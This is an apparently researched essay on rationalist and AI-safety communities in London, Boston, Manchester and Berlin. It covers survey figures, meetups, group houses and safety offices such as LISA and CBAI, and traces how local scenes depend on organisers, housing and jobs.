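Alexander suspected that most cities lacked such people. The proportion of women was almost twice as high among the organisers as among his readers, and when he asked for a volunteer in a city with no regular meetup, a woman usually came forward. He took this as evidence that local groups were far below the limit set by the number of interested people and lacked something else, perhaps social initiative. This supports the view that scenes depend on organisers, although his evidence concerns who starts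 meetups and has little to do with who keeps them going for years.

### Effective altruists in London and the Bay Area

The 2024 EA Survey came after the new offices opened, but it covers a different population: people involved in effective altruism who chose to fill it in. Respondents reported where they live, where they come from, how engaged they are, how satisfied they are with the community and whether they belong to a local group. Satisfaction was a little lower in Britain and the United States than in the rest of Europe. The results are shares of respondents, so they don't provide a count of people in any city.

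London had the most respondents, with 6.7% of the total. The San Francisco Bay Area followed with 5.7%, then Washington with 3.8% and New York with 3.3%. Boston, which had the biggest crowds of Alexander's readers, ranked below all four. Most respondents lived outside the major hubs.

London's share of survey respondents has stayed fairly high over the years, while the Bay Area's has been lower in recent surveys than in early ones. But a keen local organiser can get many more people to answer, and the survey's analysts warn against treating changes in a city's share as growth or decline. The figures therefore don't establish that the movement's centre shifted towards London as AI safety jobs arrived.

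The survey's figures on local groups at first seem to support the idea that jobs came without a social life. Only 25.8% of British respondents and 21.9% of American ones belonged to a local EA group, compared with 40 to 80% in many other countries. Among the large hubs, London and especially the Bay Area had low membership.

The Bay Area result casts doubt on that reading, because it suggests that low group membership could mean either a rich social life or hardly any. Effective altruists in Berkeley presumably have plenty of company, yet few of the region's respondents belong to a local group. People who have been involved for years may see their friends at home and at work and not need a group. In a small city, the group may be the only way anyone hears of the survey, so nearly everyone who answers it is a member.

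About half of the Londoners who answered (49%) put themselves in the top category of engagement, close to Washington's 51% but well below Oxford's 72%. The figure was 41% for Britain as a whole and 24% for the United States. British respondents also gave AI risk a higher priority than Americans did. So London has many committed effective altruists who don't belong to a local group. They could be involved through an employer, friends or a funder, but the survey data don't show which.

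About a third of respondents in Britain (34.1%) came from another country, compared with 12.4% of those in the United States. Many must have arrived without old friends nearby, which gives them a reason to look for housemates and shared dinners. The survey doesn't show whether they found these among rationalists, because it is about effective altruism, and a Londoner who reads LessWrong but has no interest in EA would probably never see it.

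### What the readers' surveys can add

The LessWrong census has more direct questions about social life. Of the 558 people who took the 2023 census, 14.1% went to LessWrong meetups regularly and another 25.8% had been once or a few times. About 18% had attended a Secular Solstice. Asked whether they otherwise met people from the community in person as part of their everyday lives, 12.2% said all the time, 14.8% said sometimes, and nearly three quarters said no. Everyday contact of the kind found in Berkeley was unusual even among people keen enough to fill in a long questionnaire.

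The published results break location down only by country. Half of the respondents lived in the United States and 34 people, or 6.2%, lived in Britain. If Britons went to meetups at the average rate, the sample would include about five regular attendees from the whole country, too few to draw conclusions about London. Comparisons over time are also unreliable, because the census had 3,083 respondents in 2016, 186 in 2022 and 558 in 2023, and the 2023 organiser was testing which places were best for advertising it.

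A newer census, announced in *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025), stayed open until early January 2026. Its organiser works on rationalist meetups around the world and uses the answers to decide how to help local groups. The organiser planned to publish an analysis later in January, but no results by city seem to be public.

The annual survey of Alexander's readers is about ten times larger. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) reports 5,975 respondents. Alexander's write-up doesn't cover where readers live, but about 5,500 people let him share their answers in a public file, which includes their country unless fewer than ten people gave the same one. With earlier years' files, someone could check whether Britain's share of readers rose after the London offices opened in 2023, but a rise would not show that readers were meeting in person.

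Readers and rationalists are also different groups, though people who study the community often have to treat them as one. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*, by the census organiser, treats either readership as a reasonable approximation of the rationalist community and uses the ACX survey mainly for its size. This may be good enough for studying opinions, but it is much weaker for studying social life. In 2017, half of Alexander's readers explicitly did not identify with LessWrong, and 54% did not identify with EA. One organiser at the time worried that rationalists with a shared background would dominate conversation at meetups and put off people who simply liked the blog. The 150 people in London in 2021 surely included some such readers.

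None of these sources includes a published count of group houses by city. In the 2023 census, 17.5% of respondents lived with roommates, but those roommates may not have been rationalists. An ACX survey has asked what kind of building readers live in, and one respondent who discussed the question on Astral Codex Ten lived in a multi-family group house. But the type of building doesn't show why people chose their housemates. The available counts, such as mingyuan's for the Bay Area, came from people who knew the houses.

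## London's rationalist scene before and after the safety jobs

Nobody has published yearly headcounts for London, but local organisers' event announcements cover about fifteen years and show roughly how often rationalists met, where, and who could come.

### Sunday afternoons in a pub

On the afternoon of Sunday 2 January 2011, LessWrong readers met in the Shakespeare's Head, a pub near Holborn. *London meetup on 2011-1-2* mentions previous meetups at the same pub, so the group had begun by 2010. The organiser also started a mailing list. Newcomers could find the table by looking for a picture of a paperclip, a joke about a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns the world into them.

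One regular counted about nine people at the London meetup in March 2011 (*London meetup, Sunday 2011-03-06 14:00, near Holborn (reminder)*, 2011). By July the group was holding a small meetup every fortnight and a larger one every two months, according to *Two-monthly London meetup*. London therefore had regular meetups within about two years of LessWrong's launch.

London's rationalist scene had much less luck with housing. In August 2013 members discussed setting up one or more shared houses, and *Rationalist households* asked people who had lived in one for advice. The Londoners considered keeping a room for visitors and for members who spent only part of the year in the city. Berkeley was already further along, and a former resident of one house there offered the spreadsheet it had used to divide the rent. Another commenter had just spent six weeks in Oxford, where the Centre for Effective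 Altruism had several houses for its interns, and described living there as like living in a normal house, but with a lot more conversation about philosophy.

The London plan stalled about a month later because its leader had gone back to university outside the city. In a later reply under *Rationalist households*, the leader suggested that a permanent London resident take over, but there is no sign that anyone did. A programmer in New Zealand was willing to move in, but probably only with a good job in London. A job offer from a local employer might have brought the programmer into the house, but the plan needed an organiser first.

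That October another organiser returned from a CFAR workshop and a stay in San Francisco with Leverage Research, whose members lived together and were trying to improve the world. *London Social Meetup (and AskMeAnything about the CFAR workshop)* (2013) invited everyone to the pub to ask about the trip. Similar trips had discouraged the Vancouver group, but the London group kept meeting.

By the end of 2015 the LessWrong label no longer fitted. *Diaspora meetup* (Hazelden, 2015) proposed advertising the same gathering to the wider "diaspora", including readers of Slate Star Codex, and telling people they didn't have to agree with the blogs or think themselves clever enough. A member suggested also inviting London's effective altruists, because the groups overlapped a fair amount. The group had discussed the change earlier, but nobody had acted on it.

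One member misread the plan and went to the pub a week early. Within an hour of the member's first message, two others had offered to keep them company. This suggests that some of the regulars were friends, which headcounts don't measure.

### A college that lends out its rooms

Newspeak House opened in east London in 2015. Its founding plan was to map the people building technology for politics, government and journalism, lend event space to existing organisers, and house about a dozen fellows a year in a five-storey building. Its dean, Edward Saperia, organises the ACX meetups there.

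The monthly rationalist meetup, now called London Rationalish, met at Newspeak House before the pandemic and returned in early 2022, when *London Rationalish meetup* announced the end of online meetings. In March the group spent an afternoon discussing what members liked and wanted to change. Newspeak House had asked for a plug in the announcement, *London Rationalish meta-meetup*, and the organiser chose to describe it as "the cool house" where interesting things were always going on.

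The organisers tried hard to put newcomers at ease. *London rationalish meetup* (2022) told readers twice that they were invited, and that they did not have to be clever, interesting or similar to the regulars. When the meetup was in a public place, they could find the group by looking for a sign or a cuddly eagle. People arrived from two o'clock and began discussing the readings at about three. Between meetups they could talk in a WhatsApp group.

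People also live at Newspeak House, which offers a one-year course for emerging leaders in political technology. Newspeak House's *Fellowship* counts more than 100 graduates. Applicants do a short written task and an interview, and those who get in can't bring a partner or family. It is therefore not a Berkeley-style group house for rationalists who simply want to live together.

Visitors can get in more easily, since anyone interested can register for Ration Club, a weekly dinner hosted by the current residents of Newspeak House. It is London's closest equivalent to Berkeley's Thursday dinners, although its purpose is to introduce people to the college. London's rationalists thus had a dependable venue and a long-serving organiser years before the safety offices opened, but the institution that hosted them had another purpose.

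### Jacob Coxon's move to San Francisco

Jacob Coxon, a former resident, became famous in September 2026 after the 27-year-old British researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could end humanity. The Wall Street Journal's profile of him, which also appeared in the Hindustan Times as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, describes London's rationalists around 2020 in unusual detail.

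Coxon studied mathematics at Cambridge, graduated in 2020 and became involved with a small group of rationalists who wanted to remake the British government. Dominic Cummings, then an adviser in Downing Street, had given them a way into politics. Coxon lived at Newspeak House and went to parties on its roof. Another guest, Logan Graham, was advising Prime Minister Boris Johnson at the time and now leads Anthropic's tests of its models for threats to national security. Coxon tried commodity trading and spent what he called a gap year in student housing with university friends. In 2023 he moved to San Francisco to work for OpenAI.

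A young Londoner could find a room, parties and influential acquaintances in rationalist circles without a job in AI safety. Anyone hoping to change the British government also had good reason to be in London, which added to the appeal of these circles. Even so, Coxon left the city for a Californian employer.

It doesn't show how often that happened. The Journal profiled Coxon because he had quit an American AI company, and had no reason to look for rooftop guests who stayed in Britain and became civil servants. Even two or three similar careers would be weak evidence of what share of people left.

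Coxon's reasons for leaving also differed from those that used to draw rationalists to Berkeley. He joined OpenAI through a six-month residency for researchers new to AI, and he worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. A friend later tried and failed to persuade him to give up pretraining. London's new safety offices would probably not have kept him, because he wanted to work on the most exciting technology he could find. His mathematical friends may also have mattered more than his rationalist ones. Three of the six members of his International Mathematical Olympiad team ended up at AI companies.

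His move therefore fits the drain that Mowshowitz complained about only loosely, since nothing in the profile suggests that Coxon ran a local group.

### The visitor who expected more

In August 2023 a visitor who knew the Bay Area was surprised by how little rationalist community there was in London, even though enough Londoners read LessWrong and the local EA community seemed active. London's rationality meetups felt different from the Bay Area's. The visitor wrote that people who simply show up in the Bay Area get invited to interesting events every week, which didn't happen in London.

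A month earlier, the London group had met for a barbecue on Newspeak House's terrace, with two essays to discuss, as Newgas (2023) announced in *London Rationalish meetup*. The visitor complained mostly about the frequency of events and about invitations. London's monthly meetup and two ACX gatherings make about 14 advertised events a year, whereas Berkeley's Thursday dinner alone happens about 50 times a year. A newcomer who went to everything in London would need months to see the same people five times.

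The visitor offered three possible explanations. The first was that Berkeley had a head start, and that geography matters more for communities than the visitor had expected. Londoners were already meeting in the pub in 2010, but the city was late with homes and organisations, and that kind of delay tends to prolong itself. A Londoner who badly wanted rationalist housemates in 2013 could wait for someone to revive the local plan, or move to Berkeley, where the houses already existed.

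The visitor also noted that Berkeley has Lightcone Infrastructure, while Britain had EA organisations but no similar rationalist one. This fits reports that the LessWrong team rebuilt Berkeley's community after the lockdowns. It explains less about earlier years, because rationalists had filled four houses on one Berkeley street by 2017, well before Lightcone ran its offices. In London, Saperia had a building but no rationalist employer. In *Astral Codex Ten London Meetup*, he asked for donations towards the autumn 2023 gathering and noted that Scott Alexander did not pay him to organise it.

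The third explanation was that people in Britain may be less weird, or that British culture may differ in some other way that makes a good rationalist community harder to build. A shortage of weirdness seems unlikely. The London group once planned a meetup for odd foods, and an organiser expected to stay only briefly at another meetup because it clashed with the No Trousers Tube Ride, an annual event where people ride the Underground without trousers. Many of Britain's effective altruists also come from abroad. British reserve about inviting near-strangers home would fit the complaint better, but nobody seems to have tested that explanation.

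London's size may matter as much as any of these. In spring 2026, the reader who had found the ACX meetup well organised but overwhelming proposed a smaller one around Beckenham, in the south-east, and planned to recruit people at the next Newspeak House social. Another reader doubted that recruiting there would work, because the people who wanted a southern meetup were the ones who found Newspeak House inconvenient to reach regularly. The journey from Beckenham takes about an hour, whereas many rationalists in Berkeley can walk to each other's homes.

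### Desks, dinners and a members' list

LISA, the shared safety office, opened the month after the visitor's complaint. In their founding statement, Fox and colleagues listed the city's advantages and then wrote that "so far little community infrastructure investment has been made". They wanted a "professional research centre" where individual researchers and small organisations could work near each other and get help with visas, accommodation and administration, so their point resembles the visitor's second explanation but is about something different. They were also seeking donations, which gave them a reason to emphasise the gap.

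The founders planned to choose members for their research ability, agreement with LISA's mission and "cultural fit". Residents, who get desks, would mostly need a record of good safety research or a convincing reference. Long-term residents would pay fees that depended on their circumstances, while a limited number of short-term visitors could work there free. Residents could also bring guests, so an accountant who enjoyed LessWrong could come as a guest but not as a resident.

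By early 2025 LISA had five full-time staff and was advertising for a chief executive. It still described its co-working space as its main project. The space housed organisations such as Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, several training programmes, and researchers affiliated with more than 50 other organisations and universities. The new chief executive would also be responsible for "growing the London AI safety community".

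Members do get company at the office, where they can have lunch and dinner every day. LISA also offers a weekly breakfast club and regular lunchtime talks to the programmes it hosts. In LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations*, Leap Labs, a small research company, praised the lunch conversations and "good vibes", and it found its first full-time research employee through the office. In LISA's *Testimonials Visiting Researchers*, an engineer who was studying a paper valued being able to put questions directly to its author. LISA picked these comments, and the woman who wrote the one for Leap Labs sat on LISA's advisory board. Still, people praising the place mostly described help with their work.

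Such an office can give its members enough social life that they don't need a rationalist meetup. It also fits Raymond Arnold's worry that safety work absorbs the people who might otherwise organise a community, since a researcher who stays at the office for dinner most nights has few evenings left to host dinner at home.

More recently LISA has become more open to outsiders. In spring 2026 its calendar included hackathons, research talks and a conversation with the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, for which more than 120 people had signed up. EA UK, which lists effective altruist events in London, also advertised a community social and a film screening at LISA's office. A drinks evening described in LISA's *How can I make AI go well?* gave priority to professionals not yet working in AI safety and matched them with people in the field for speed networking.

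Most of this is recruitment or professional exchange. *Saturday AI Safety Studio*, a series held at LISA from May 2026, took 15 people per cohort after an application and a screening call, and its organisers stressed that it was not "a casual networking drinks". Outsiders who are curious about AI safety careers can now get into LISA fairly easily. The community social is the best sign of more informal socialising. LISA is mainly a place for desks and events, with a good social life for people who already belong there.

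Arcadia, which had no official connection with LISA, ran another London office. It accepted people working on a wider range of causes, most of whom came as individuals, and aimed its events at students and young professionals new to AI safety.

*Paperclip Club AI Safety Meetup*, an undated invitation, described London's technical alignment scene as "small but growing" and said that most people had had little chance to socialise with staff from other labs. The organisers wanted a relaxed evening of "putting names to faces and making friends", open only to people working on technical alignment research. They held it at Newspeak House, which the older rationalist group also used.

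### The meetups after 2023

The professional field is now large enough to fill a conference. On 2 and 3 March 2026, the safety nonprofit FAR.AI hosted more than 200 researchers, policymakers and others at the *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). Some of them had presumably travelled to London for it.

The rationalist meetup seems to have changed very little. *2025-10-12* (philh, 2025) is an invitation to discuss two LessWrong posts at a newly bought flat. The group met there on a Sunday in October 2025, with people arriving from two and the discussion starting around three, much as in 2022. A workshop and a monthly reading group are too different to compare by size, but the group itself met every fortnight in mid-2011 and monthly in 2025, so the safety jobs have not made its advertised meetups more frequent. The move from a public venue to someone's home may even be a sign of closer friendship,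 as long as newcomers are comfortable going there.

The ACX gathering also still happens twice a year. Saperia organised the autumn 2025 meetup at Newspeak House (*London ACX Meetup Fall 2025*, 2025) and another there in May 2026, with a suggested donation of £20 and sessions proposed by participants. One first-timer, quoted in *Astral Codex Ten London Meetup*, had planned to drop in for an hour but stayed until half past ten. The meetup coordinator Skyler ended a European tour in London in autumn 2024 with a talk on local organising, Newspeak House's *The Rationalist Approach to Community Organising on a Global Scale*.

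None of these announcements describes the hosts as safety workers or mentions support from a safety office. Some attendees probably work in safety, and LISA staff may hold unadvertised parties. But the public record fits a scene that predates the jobs and has continued alongside them without obvious growth.

### A group house in the Kent countryside

The clearest link between AI safety and shared living near London is a group house about an hour away by train, which its residents call the Hogwarts School of Alignment and Rationality. They hosted a working retreat there for people who had come to an EA conference in London. In their undated invitation, *Post-EAG London AI x-Safety Co-working Retreat*, they called it their "new group house" and promised large rooms, a garden, a swimming pool and many cats. They also warned that everyone would have to help with the cooking and other work because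 there was no dedicated organiser.

From 4 to 8 September 2025, the house hosted volunteers improving a website of AI safety resources, under the title *AISafety.com Hackathon 2025* (2025). Single rooms were again unavailable, and guests who needed time alone would have to take a walk. *Hogwarts' 2025 Winter Secular Solstice Celebration* (2025) announced a long weekend of rest and celebration from 19 to 22 December.

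This is a group house in the full sense, and strangers could visit by signing up for an event. Its name and guests suggest that interest in AI safety helped create it, although the residents' jobs are not public. Without a founding date, it is hard to say whether the house came after London's new offices. It can't add much to weekday social life in London, because even the shorter train ride between San Francisco and Berkeley keeps friends apart.

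There is little trace of rationalist homes closer to the centre. Newspeak House advertised *Beyond the Nuclear Flat*, an evening on shared living in general, where people could compare how homes choose members, treat guests and settle conflicts. Three or four rationalists renting a flat in Hackney would leave no public trace, so there could be from none to dozens of such homes.

In 2024 someone added a London celebration on 19 December to *Secular Solstice Round Up 2024* (2024). A year later the only British entry in *Solstice Season 2025* was the solstice weekend at the Kent house, while New York, Seattle and Chicago each had a celebration in the city. People add their own events to these lists, so Londoners may have held one without posting it. The Kent solstice seems to be the latest dated public event at the house, and it is unclear whether the group still lived there a year later.

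## Boston's rationalist scene before and after the safety groups

Boston's rationalists had a large group house in the city, which London's never managed to set up. The Boston group lost theirs about five years before CBAI formed, so Boston is a good place to see how much a scene depends on one house and how much on its organisers.

### The Citadel

Rationalists had been meeting in Boston since 2009, but Baron and Beal, who were active in the city's EA groups, thought the community became firmly established only around 2013, when several members moved into a house they called the Citadel. A graduate student who went to the Boston meetup every few weeks had visited a rationalist house in New York and envied the residents, who saw each other every day. The student proposed a similar house in Boston at a meetup, several people signed up, and that summer they found a seven-bedroom flat in Somerville,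 next to Cambridge.

The bedrooms opened onto large common areas on two floors, so residents kept running into each other. The founder could announce an evening of goal-setting or habit training and get enough housemates to join. Soon after moving in, the founder wrote that this time there was no obvious reason for it to end.

Outsiders could come too. *Meetup : Cambridge, MA Meetup* (2013) announced the first gathering at the house for 29 September. The group met every Sunday at two to chat, hear a presentation, talk in smaller groups and then walk to a restaurant for dinner. The Citadel also hosted a weekly productivity check-in called the Order of the Sphex, and meetups on writing, machine learning and AI safety. The house was never the only venue, and by February 2014 the Sunday meetups alternated between it and a classroom at MIT, according to *Meetup : Boston* (2014).

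People who knew the house disagree about why it closed. Baron and Beal wrote that it dissolved in 2017, caught between the landlord and the city's housing authorities. In an online discussion three years later, one person said the landlord had evicted the residents in late 2016 or 2017. Another replied that the residents had negotiated an early end to the lease so the landlord could make repairs, but was told this was wrong. None of these people blamed Berkeley, and their accounts may partly fit together, since a dispute with housing authorities could easily have led to repairs.

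The Citadel lost people to jobs elsewhere. Baron and Beal mention former members at DeepMind's safety team, CFAR and the new LessWrong. Boston's rationalist scene was therefore supplying staff to safety organisations years before the city had many of its own. It isn't clear how many of them left before the house closed, or whether they would have found another lease if they had stayed.

Those who remained tried twice to replace it. The first attempt, a smaller house called the Sunshine Regiment Treefort, was less successful culturally and lasted a year, and the second failed.

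### "Defunct" in early 2019

In early 2019, Baron and Beal described the local rationalist community as "defunct" in a review of Boston's 2018 EA activities. They meant the community that had centred on the Citadel. Beal had started a monthly Slate Star Codex meetup, but it lost momentum after two sessions. Someone else had since taken it over, and the new organiser's first meetup had gone well.

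But the crowd that came to meet Scott Alexander that autumn, and the organiser who moved to Boston in November to be near rationalist friends, suggest that the readers and at least some of the friendships had survived. Boston had lost a regular place to meet and people to run it. The MIT classroom had apparently not been enough to keep the old group together, probably because it had no residents who would be there anyway.

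The EA groups were in better shape. From late 2018, Julia Wise, who worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism, cooked a monthly dinner at her home for anyone interested. Her group was older than the organised EA movement, and it didn't lose its leaders to graduation every few years as the student groups did. Few of the guests came every month. Students in the EA groups at MIT and Harvard Law School were also running reading groups on AI safety. CBAI later grew out of this kind of student organising, and the rationalist house seems to have had little to do with it.

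Baron and Beal found almost no technical AI safety work in the Boston area. Many talented members eventually left for jobs in other cities, and the Bay Area especially attracted them because it had both EA organisations and a social centre. If Baron and Beal were right, a local safety employer could have helped Boston keep its people.

In the autumn of 2020, when many Californians were thinking of moving, a resident posted a list of reasons to choose Boston. People who knew the city said it had many rationalists but no hub. A group house in Cambridge was running LessWrong meetups, and in normal times there was a monthly EA dinner. One person who used to go to the LessWrong group most weeks had stopped after having children. Another remembered the scene as much more active and easier to join in the Citadel years.

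The resident who posted the list also had a large circle of friends from college. As students, they had made signs for ideas that kept coming up in conversation, and one read "move to Boston". Twelve years later, about 85% of the group lived in Boston. In the post, the resident also praised the city's range of industries, its programming jobs and its big old houses, which suit people who want to share. The resident's main complaint was the rent, which before the pandemic was about $2,800 a month for two bedrooms near the subway.

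One commenter thought any second-best city has trouble attracting ambitious people, because those who care about being in the best place and can move have already gone there. Another saw this as an advantage, recalling that the college dorm with the best culture was the run-down one far from campus.

Boston therefore had a house running meetups again about two years before CBAI existed. This first, modest recovery can't have been CBAI's doing.

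### A month of meetups

In January 2023 Scott Alexander introduced Skyler Crossman, a new worldwide meetup coordinator, as "Skyler from the Boston group", according to the fan-made reference article *Skyler*. Crossman also organises in Boston, and the group's calendars show how the scene has developed since.

LessWrong's *Boston Slate Star Codex / Astral Codex Ten* lists about a dozen events, apparently from 2024, including a talk on prediction markets, a philosophy book club and a feedback session billed as "time to overthrow the organizers". A separate Cambridge group posted ten events on LessWrong between February and September 2025. Its members practised judging how confident they should be in their answers, tried variations on the prisoner's dilemma, and celebrated Petrov Day, which honours the Soviet officer who decided that a 1983 warning of nuclear attack was false.

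The two groups later partly merged, Crossman reported in *March Meetups* (2026). Calendars from three months make a rough comparison possible:

| Month | Group events | Events with Crossman as a host |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 6 | 5 |
| March 2026 | 8 | 4 |
| May 2026 | 13 | 6 |

The October count leaves out a session the organisers cancelled, and the March count leaves out a public lecture. Some of the increase may come from better record-keeping, since the lists Crossman compiled are incomplete. Still, the group seems to have become busier and less reliant on one person.

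The May figure combines the 12 events in *May Meetups!* (2026), one of them online, with the spring ACX gathering on 2 May. Seven of these were board game nights. On Saturday 9 May, for example, members could walk round an arboretum at three and play games at someone's home from six. The next day they met to check the predictions in *AI 2027*, an essay that sets out month by month how AI might advance, and to make new ones. Later in the month they met to discuss a short story. The online event introduced people going to LessOnline, the festival at Lighthaven, to rationalists attending from other cities.

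Boston's rationalists advertised nearly as many events in May as London's rationalists do in a year, though the London group may also hold many gatherings, such as board game nights, without advertising them.

The organisers also tried to make the first visit easy. In *Reminder*, Elton (2026) invited people to the May gathering even if they felt awkward or weren't typical readers of the blog, and promised pizza. The previous October, Crossman had given an introductory lecture on rationality where experienced members could answer newcomers' questions.

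Members had begun arranging some climbing and dinners at short notice, without putting them on the calendar. One Boston organiser looking for a free evening for board games found only Tuesday clear in a week that included a housewarming on Saturday, two dinners on Sunday and visitors from out of town on Monday. A newcomer would have fewer plans. The organiser didn't claim that Boston matched the Bay Area, but reckoned it was possible to spend every evening of the week with between half a dozen and two dozen people from these circles.

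Boston also holds its own midwinter ritual. *2025 Boston Solstice, Dec 27* (Crossman, 2025) announced an evening in Somerville about two weeks after New York's gathering, which many Bostonians could have attended. Crossman had also run the New York weekend a year earlier, according to *NYC Secular Solstice and East Coast Rationalist Megameetup* (2024), so the two cities' winter gatherings depended partly on the same person.

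In *Post-ACX Everywhere Welcomes, and October Events* (2025), Crossman compared the Boston community to open-source software, which anyone may contribute to but a few "core maintainers" keep going, and asked for more organisers. Beal cancelled the second of two meetings on a local voters' guide and moved the work online because so few people came to the first, which was held in Malden, half an hour out by subway.

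In March Crossman was still asking for someone to host board games on the 18th so that the group wouldn't miss a week. By May three people were sharing the hosting on Wednesdays. Beal, who had called the community defunct seven years earlier, was likely to co-host another event that month.

The group no longer depends on one building. In May it met at a brewery, a market, a public roof garden and several other places, including at least two members' homes. If one of the homes stopped hosting, most events would still happen. The group would suffer more if Crossman moved to Berkeley, though probably less than it would have in October.

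There are other groups nearby. FractalU Boston, modelled on a project in New York, organises classes that volunteers teach in living rooms and dance studios. It began in summer 2025 (FractalU Boston, *Summer 2025 Courses*, 2025) and had reached a third term by spring 2026 (FractalU Boston, *FBU Spring 2026 Courses*, 2026). Crossman advertised it to the ACX group and encouraged members to teach. Forecasting enthusiasts have their own meetup, as does "This Part of Twitter", a loose circle of people who met online.

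### Offices in Harvard Square

When the founders of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative announced it in late 2022, they said the area needed more office space and community events for people interested in AI safety, as well as research and jobs. The EA charity Effective Ventures was already planning a much larger office in Harvard Square. Ahmid, who managed the project, expected it to open in the first half of 2023, with one part for students and the people who recruited them and another for about 40 professionals.

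Open Philanthropy's *EVF USA Harvard Square Coworking Space* records a grant of $7,644,020 to lease and refurbish the office. It sounds like a good place to make friends. The design firm's project page, Corgan's *Effective Ventures Harvard Square Renovation*, describes a podcast studio, a meditation room, a sofa in the style of a conversation pit and a café that doubles as an event space.

A commenter on *Say nay to the Bay as the default* expected Boston to develop some of Berkeley's social dynamics, including its status pyramid, once "a certain office space" opened in Cambridge. The prediction was never properly tested. A reader who asked for news in Ahmid's announcement thread was told that the plan "didn't pan out, unfortunately". *Dyer Brown Designs a Future-Forward Office in Tech-Driven Harvard Square*, published in the design magazine i+s in February 2025, describes an office in the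 square "originally conceived for a nonprofit".

A month later, Topaz and Covarrubias (2025) asked in *Interested in working from a new Boston AI Safety Hub?* who would use a shared safety office in Harvard Square. They worked with Kairos, which trains people entering the field, and wanted something like Constellation or LISA. The space would have had 24 rooms and open desks, and may have been the same empty office. They wanted it mainly for researchers, policy staff and small organisations, with some room for students and professors. They hoped to move in by late summer or early autumn but had not committed to a lease.

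The office seems never to have opened, at least under Kairos. When Kairos (2026) announced $50 million in new funding, it described its programmes and expansion plans at length but did not include a Boston office among them. Most of its team works remotely, with the Bay Area as its centre.

CBAI has an office in Harvard Square, where research fellows can work at any hour and share space with the Harvard and MIT student groups. It also gives fellows housing for the ten-week programme, free lunch and dinner every weekday, and outings around the city. They therefore have less reason than most newcomers to look for rationalist housemates.

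### Do safety workers come to the meetups?

The two groups talk about the same things. In October 2025 the meetup regulars were reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the danger of advanced AI. In May 2026 Crossman planned a session on how AI might go well, which was closer to research than to a social evening. The aim was to write something up, so Crossman accepted only about half of the people who asked to come.

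Events that both groups clearly share are harder to find. The list from 2024 includes an AI safety salon with the researcher Steve Omohundro and a party for people who had attended an EA conference. The lightning talks that summer were a joint event with AICamp, a network for AI developers, so they are little evidence about safety staff. Crossman told members about Soares's talk at Harvard in March 2026 but added that, as far as Crossman knew, nobody from the local rationalist community was involved in running it.

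Safety organisations mostly invite their own people. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Meet-up Boston*, with CBAI and Kairos among the hosts, was meant mainly for professionals and researchers. Everyone who registered started on a waiting list, and 41 people went. In spring 2026, CBAI advertised for a *Workshops and Events Lead* to run monthly networking events in the city, choose whom to invite, and run weekend workshops for about 40 students at a time. CBAI and FAR.AI announced the *Cambridge AI Research Directions (CAIRD) Workshop* (2026) for 28 September as invitation-only, though people could apply.

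Crossman's messages also suggest that not many of the regulars worked in AI safety. In them, Crossman recommends EA, forecasting, Fractal and Twitter groups to newcomers, but not CBAI or the student safety groups. Those groups would probably be on the list if many regulars worked in the field.

Many individuals could still take part in both scenes. Neither side publishes guest lists, the hosts' jobs are mostly unknown, and a safety researcher wouldn't stand out at a board game night. The number of people who might attend is also growing. Cambridge Day reported that Anthropic, which had about 50 staff in Cambridge, was leasing an office for 120, although many of them presumably don't work on safety. Any of them can go to the brewery on a Wednesday without an invitation. CBAI's fellows can too, but they would miss their free dinner.

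## What other cities show about jobs, organisers and housing

London and Boston had rationalist meetups before they had safety jobs, so neither city clearly shows the effect of jobs or organisers alone. Manchester never gained the jobs, but someone there tried very hard to build a rationalist community.

### Manchester and the Kernel Project

In 2017 a British rationalist moved to Manchester with an initial team to start the Kernel Project, and published a long essay explaining why. The project aimed to make its members better at getting things done and to build "multi-decade social institutions". The founder expected to stay in the city long enough to see grandchildren grow up there.

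The plan was based on a theory about turnover. People who expect to deal with each other for years have reason not to cheat, because the victim will remember it, but if everyone moves on after a few months, a good reputation matters little and cheating becomes worthwhile. The founder thought people came and went too quickly in Berkeley to invest much in each other, and generally ruled out capital cities because they fill up with people pursuing careers. Manchester had jobs in many industries, good public transport and cheap homes. The founder was living there on slightly under £500 a month. A house in the area the group wanted cost about £125,000, compared with about $1 million in Berkeley.

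Some readers liked the criticism of Berkeley more than the proposed solution. One thought relying on a big city full of competent people was much less risky than relying on a new founder. Another, who had already listed reasons for not moving to Manchester, read the founder's blog and became more certain that the culture would be a bad fit.

The members shared a house for about nine months. Only one had been willing to sign the tenancy and take on the bills, and that person came back from a trip to find the others gone. The tenant wrote publicly that the others owed about £3,000 between them. The founder, who had also lived there, disputed the amounts and replied that the tenant might owe the others thousands for damage caused by negligence. The two also argued about a period without hot water, the design of a second house that the tenant had bought and offered to the project, and the tenant's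 decision to contact one housemate's business associates and another's family. Their exchange doesn't establish who was right about the money.

The founder had warned in the launch essay that anyone who walked out on the rent would have to pay in full unless they were in financial hardship. Those who refused would face court and appear on a public list for five years. These rules didn't help when the housemates disagreed about who owed what. The tenant declared the community doomed, because nobody can run a shared house if people don't reliably pay their share.

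mingyuan (2018), in *Manchester SSC Meetup*, listed an August gathering under the Kernel Project's name. By about 2021, a former organiser of the city's meetups knew of 30 to 50 rationalists, effective altruists and ACX readers in and around Manchester, although about 11 million people lived within an hour's travel. Nine had come to the first ACX meetup that year. As far as the organiser knew, nobody in the city had a paid job at a rationalist or EA organisation. The organiser blamed the lack of a committed scene on small numbers and on the absence of institutional support from the wider community.

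The meetups, which require far less trust than sharing a tenancy, continued anyway. In *Manchester*, Bryn (2025) invited readers to the Wharf, a pub the group had met beside in 2018, and the group planned to meet there again in April 2026. Effective Altruism Manchester also uses the pub and scheduled a discussion there for March 2026 about when advanced AI might arrive.

Manchester is only weak evidence that a strong scene needs jobs, because the city also had few rationalists and the ones who cared most fell out with each other. An AI safety employer might have helped mainly by bringing in new people after the first housemates left.

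### Berlin

Berlin also has few AI safety employers, but it hosts one of the world's largest rationalist social gatherings. *LessWrong Community Weekend 2026* (2026) invited applications for the 13th weekend, a four-day event for more than 250 people from Europe and beyond. Volunteers organise it without a marketing budget and rely on past guests to tell their friends. If the event has run every year, it began in 2014, well before the safety offices opened in London.

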